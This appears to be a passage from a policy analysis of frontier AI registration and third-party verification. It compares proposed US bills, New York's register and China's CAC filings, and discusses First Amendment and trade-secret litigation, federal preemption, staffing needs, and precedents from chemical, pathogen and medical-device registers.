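Under the bill, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if the expected benefits of its model outweigh the catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits but might cause a $1 trillion disaster. It passes if the chance of disaster is 1 percent, which makes the expected harm $10 billion, but fails if the chance is 3 percent, which makes it $30 billion. No present evaluation can reliably distinguish a 1 percent chance from a 3 percent chance, so the decision would rest largely on the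 verifier's judgement.

The immaturity of the tests is a stronger argument against requiring a pass mark for release than against testing. An examiner who cannot quantify the risk may still notice that the developer's own tests were superficial or left out a whole field.

The last objection is delay, since a 45-day wait before each release would matter to a company whose competitors release new models every few months. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this because the verifier works alongside the developer and nobody has to approve a release. But a dangerous model could then be on sale before the next report. If METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, six months between reports covers as much progress as a year used to. Verifiers must report within seven days when a finding no longer holds, which would help if they noticed the change.

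If a waiting period applies only to release, the company can keep using the model internally while officials test it, and several of this summer's incidents happened while models were still in internal use. The SAFE AI Act would close this gap, but it would delay the developer's research as well as its sales.

### How an examiner uses the register

The FRONTIER Act would create a register whose entries would be almost identical to New York's disclosure statements and contain no information about models. A large developer would have to renew its entry every year and would pay $10,000 for each day without one, ten times New York's penalty. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the act "a visibility bill at heart", and nearly all of that visibility would come from the audits and reports rather than the register.

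Officials could use the register to see which registered companies had not hired an auditor and to decide where to send examiners first. The list of owners would not describe a model's risks, but it would help officials check whether an investor in the developer also had a stake in its auditor.

Without a register of models, an examiner would still have to start by asking which models the company had, including unreleased ones. In Europe, the Commission already learns which very large models exist from the notices that providers send under Article 52.

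The FRONTIER Act would apply the same thresholds to registration and yearly audits, so a company that should have registered but didn't would probably have no auditor either. Officials might still find it through its chip suppliers' records.

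## How far China's experience carries over

China's registry is the largest working example of AI registration, and it suggests an argument from precedent:

1. China has registered thousands of AI services.
2. A government can therefore register AI systems on a large scale.
3. A Western government would need to register only a few frontier developers, which should be easier.
4. It could therefore register them and learn what it needs to know.

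If the CAC can process thousands of filings, a Western government can surely process a dozen. But China's experience is weaker evidence that the filings would be useful, because a Western government would want to know something other than what Chinese officials have learned, which is who runs which public service and how chatbots answer sensitive questions.

### What the registry is for

The CAC uses its registry to manage online information, where failures quickly become visible. When a chatbot produces banned text, a user sees it, and officials can check by entering the same question. If the forms leave out something important, the CAC can notice within weeks and ask for it in later filings.

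Officials get no such feedback on catastrophic risk. A Western register could miss a dangerous model for years without its entries looking any less complete. Even if the CAC is satisfied with its registry, that is weak evidence that a similar one would warn a government of a catastrophe.

The registry is a better precedent for addressing ordinary harms to consumers. Pi and colleagues say the algorithm filing deals with how a service affects its users. A Western government worried about manipulative recommendations or chatbots for children could borrow much of the form.

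### A few large filers

A register with thousands of entries is useful even if some companies are missing. If the 3,787 entities in China's registry were 95% of those that should have filed, about 200 would be missing, and officials would still have a good picture of the industry. But if one of five frontier developers failed to file, a fifth of the register would be missing, possibly including the most capable model.

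Having few companies to register also has an advantage. The CAC relies on templates because it deals with so many companies, most of which have filed only one algorithm. An office with five or ten filers could write separate questions for each, meet the engineers and ask follow-up questions, provided the companies had to answer.

Chinese filings contain what they do partly because officials have the informal power to keep a product offline until they are satisfied, which gives companies a strong reason to answer. A Western register could use identical forms and get less detailed answers, because a developer could supply only what the statute required and challenge any further demand in court. The European Commission can withdraw a model from the market, but only by a formal decision that the provider can contest.

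McKernon and colleagues would pressure developers through their customers, partly because the number of auditors limits what a public agency can enforce. But they doubt that any government below the national level has enough authority to make businesses check their models, and New York has not tried to make them do so.

### Compelled speech

In the United States, a company can challenge a duty to report under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. How strictly a court examines the duty depends on what the company has to say:

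| What the company must say | Standard of review | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| "Purely factual and non-controversial" information about its business | The *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 Supreme Court case | A reasonable connection to a legitimate aim |
| Other commercial speech | Intermediate scrutiny | A substantial interest that the duty directly advances |
| Other speech | Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored duty |

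On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled on two California climate laws. The US Chamber of Commerce, the American Farm Bureau Federation and several California business groups had sued to block them (Stempel 2026, *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*). SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 would require companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change.

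The Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the judges treated these figures as commercial speech because they were factual and useful to investors. The judges also credited studies in which mandatory reporting cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent.

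The court reached the opposite conclusion about emissions from suppliers and customers, which a company often has to estimate. SB 261 also failed. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court objected that the law made companies predict uncertain events, such as future legislation, and express value judgments on a politically contested subject.

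If courts treat AI in the same way, a registry could probably ask for a model's training compute, its parameter count and the results of tests the developer has run. A test result, such as the model completing 14 of 20 hacking tasks, is a fact about the company's own work. A duty to state how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe, or to describe what customers do with it, would be harder to defend. Exact figures are also the easiest for officials to check, which gives a legislature another reason to ask for them.

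The safety documents required by California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fall between these examples. Both laws ask a large developer to summarize risk assessments it made under its own framework, which is closer to reporting a fact than what SB 261 required. But the assessments contain predictions, and a company could argue that the subject is politically contested. Spangler reports that President Trump has called worst-case scenarios about AI a "hoax".

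The ruling is less than two months old, and the judges were divided. It is also preliminary, deciding only which claims were likely to succeed, and federal courts in New York do not have to follow it. A confidential report to a regulator may also be easier to defend than a public one, since the company does not have to address the public.

After the ruling, a lower court must decide whether SB 253 can survive without its rules on suppliers and customers. If it can't, California will probably lose the factual reports as well. A registry law that mixes plain facts with contested forecasts runs the same risk unless its parts can clearly stand alone. The judges also suggested that California could regulate emissions directly instead of requiring reports about them. Similarly, a state that can't make an AI developer publish a risk forecast might still be able to require tests or safeguards. Limits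 on mandatory disclosure could therefore push legislators towards stricter rules.

### Trade secrets and public records

A more direct test is xAI's lawsuit to block AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data covering twelve topics. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), xAI argues that the law takes its trade secrets, compels it to speak and is unconstitutionally vague.

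The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property without compensation, and trade secrets can count as property. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that the outcome of such a claim depends on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information. California passed the law in 2024 but applied it to models released since January 2022, which helps xAI's case. A registry would be easier to defend if the government announced its questions before developers began training.

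xAI must also show that California's law would force it to reveal something valuable. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published general summaries, and if California accepts these, xAI will find it hard to claim that compliance reveals secrets. But the law would then survive partly because it allows vague answers, and readers would learn little from them.

In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend California's training-data disclosure law while xAI's challenge to it continues. The judge wrote that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026), but also saw "a distinct possibility" that the company would eventually win (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026). xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on November 18 to reverse the decision,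 and the court had not ruled by November 28 (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

The case could affect disclosure rules well beyond those on training data. xAI wants courts to apply the lenient *Zauderer* test only to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising or, as a fallback, only to speech that proposes a sale. Sokhansanj warns that this would call into question SB 53, the RAISE Act and many financial, environmental and health disclosures. The Supreme Court recently declined to revisit the test in a dispute over cigarette warnings.

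Legislators can reduce the trade-secret problem by having developers file with a regulator instead of publishing, and can also allow redactions. Under the RAISE Act, a developer that removes a secret from a published document must keep the full version for five years, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Older registers also publish only part of what they collect. The EU's chemicals register, for example, publishes how a substance is classified and labelled but keeps its full composition and manufacturing process confidential.

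Whether a government can keep a filing confidential depends on public-records law. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, though companies and journalists often disagree about what qualifies. New York's exemptions do not cover disclosure statements, so if DIGIT planned to add technical questions to those statements, developers would have good reason to ask the legislature for a new exemption first.

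### Federal efforts to override state laws

Congress could also abolish New York's register. A valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can bar states from regulating a subject altogether. The president has less power to override state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center has opposed every federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025.

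Trump's executive order of that month therefore relied largely on litigation. It created a task force to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the New York and California laws possible prime targets. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that more states were regulating AI despite the order.

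In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). It covered laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). New York's filing duty applies to development, so the bill would probably have suspended the state's register.

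Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law by early December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December 1 panel where Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, objected to a three-year ban because it would leave states unable to respond to any new risks that appeared. He wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and states to handle fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections, and Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, wanted one national standard.

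Frontier AI fits Fiefia's federal category, and a federal register would have advantages over New York's, including national reach. But a ban on state laws without a federal replacement would leave no register. The CAC does not face this problem, because provincial offices send it their cases for a final decision.

### Who would read the filings

New York's first full-time employee for AI oversight, announced on September 21, 2026, is Marc Gilman, the oversight office's deputy director. He is a technology lawyer who previously ran compliance at an AI security company. That background suits running a register of names, addresses and owners, but officials who examine capability evaluations will need to understand how the tests work.

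The office can build on the experience of the Department of Financial Services, to which it belongs. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the department as a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade.

Little is public about how many people do comparable work elsewhere. The CAC completed about two large-model filings a day in September and October 2026, so it must have a large staff, get plenty of help from provincial offices and contractors, or review filings fairly briefly, but outsiders can't tell which.

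A Western office would need fewer people than China's but would have to do more thorough work. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about half a year of one person's time. Repeating it twice a year at five developers would occupy five full-time employees (5 × 2 × 0.5). Also assessing the risks of biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control would bring the total to twenty, if each took as long. That is a small agency by government standards, so close examination is feasible with so few filers. It is less certain that New York can hire twenty people able to do this work.

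### Chemicals, pathogens, drugs and devices

McKernon and colleagues base their case for registration mainly on other industries. Several of these registers collect safety information as well as names:

| Register | Who must register | What they supply | How officials check |
|---|---|---|---|
| REACH, the EU's chemicals register | Companies that make or import more than one tonne of a substance a year | The substance's identity, uses, safety data and toxicity | European and national authorities evaluate submissions; substances of high concern need authorization |
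| US Select Agent Program | Organizations that handle listed pathogens and toxins | Which agents they hold, who has access, safety and security measures | Inspections; background checks on key people |
| US drug and device registers | Manufacturers, among others | Facilities, products and activities; for devices, also the model and version | Approval before sale for some products; reports of harm afterwards |
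| China's large-model filing | Providers of generative AI to the public | Documents, a self-assessment and test accounts | Officials question the model before launch |

REACH's tonnage thresholds are a useful comparison for a compute threshold. Tonnage is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to how much harm a chemical could do, just as training compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. REACH also makes companies supply safety data, whereas under the 2024 proposal by McKernon and colleagues, developers would submit only the results of tests they had chosen to run. However, a chemical's composition does not change after registration, while a developer may update its model every few weeks.

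Medical device registers handle new versions better than China's algorithm registry does. A similar rule for AI models, giving each version its own identifier, would have separated DeepSeek's later models from the product it filed in June 2024. Doctors, patients and manufacturers also report harm after a device goes on sale. These reports help officials notice frequent, moderate failures, but a report after a catastrophe would come too late. Regulators can judge a device against its intended use, but a general-purpose AI model has too many uses for that.

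The Select Agent Program fits the frontier AI problem more closely than China's registry does. A laboratory that holds a dangerous agent has to register even if it never sells anything. An equivalent rule for AI would cover models that a company uses only internally. Laboratories also have to report who has access and how they prevent theft, and inspectors visit to check.

Under this program, the government publishes a list of dangerous agents, so a laboratory knows whether it has to register. Nobody can list dangerous AI models in advance, because someone has to test a model to learn whether it is dangerous. A compute threshold could serve as a first filter, followed by inspections. But a laboratory also needs to be registered before it may hold a listed agent, so the program is a licence by the test used earlier. Legislators who want inspections without a licence would have to depart from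 this precedent.

McKernon and colleagues cite these registers to show that registration is ordinary, but they reject licences and mandatory standards for AI. The registers they cite for chemicals, pathogens and drugs all come with inspection, evaluation or approval, so the comparison supports more supervision than they propose. Uncertainty about which precautions work is a good reason to delay licensing, but an inspector can already check whether a developer restricts access to its weights as it said in its filing.

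### State control or ordinary registration

Critics of registration can cite China as a warning. The CAC began by registering algorithms that recommend news and later gained the power to hold back chatbots. Unlike chemicals and medical devices, AI models produce political speech. An official who could delay a model's release might press its developer to change the model's answers about an election, and there might be no written record of the pressure.

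Critics have some grounds for expecting a register to grow, given the plans of those who support registration. McKernon and colleagues deny that their register is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list measures it could later support, including licences, limits on who may use the most powerful models, and compulsory off switches. When Governor Hochul announced New York's first hire, she said the state could also look into safeguards such as a "kill switch". Such measures may be justified, but a company deciding whether to support a register would reasonably take them into account.

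Other critics worry about innovation. Schruers argues that conflicting state rules cost small businesses most and could lead some services to leave a state. This is a weak objection to New York's register, which does not cover small businesses. It would be stronger if many states created registers with different definitions of a frontier model.

Supporters see registration as a routine form of business regulation. A food plant that supplies the American market registers its name, address, contact details and the categories of food it handles, so it tells the government more about its products than New York's disclosure statement requires a developer to disclose about its models. McKernon and colleagues add that early information can let officials address a problem with a light measure before it needs a heavy one. Support also crosses party lines. Fiefia, for example, plans to reintroduce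 a Utah bill that would require AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents.

The Chinese comparison applies when a register lets officials ask about political content and keep a product offline until they are satisfied with the answer. New York's register allows neither, and the First Amendment would give a developer strong grounds to resist if officials tried. But that protection works best in court, and a company that needs a regulator's goodwill may prefer to comply with an informal request. A statute could reduce this danger by barring questions about political views in a model's output and requiring officials to record every change they ask a developer to make.
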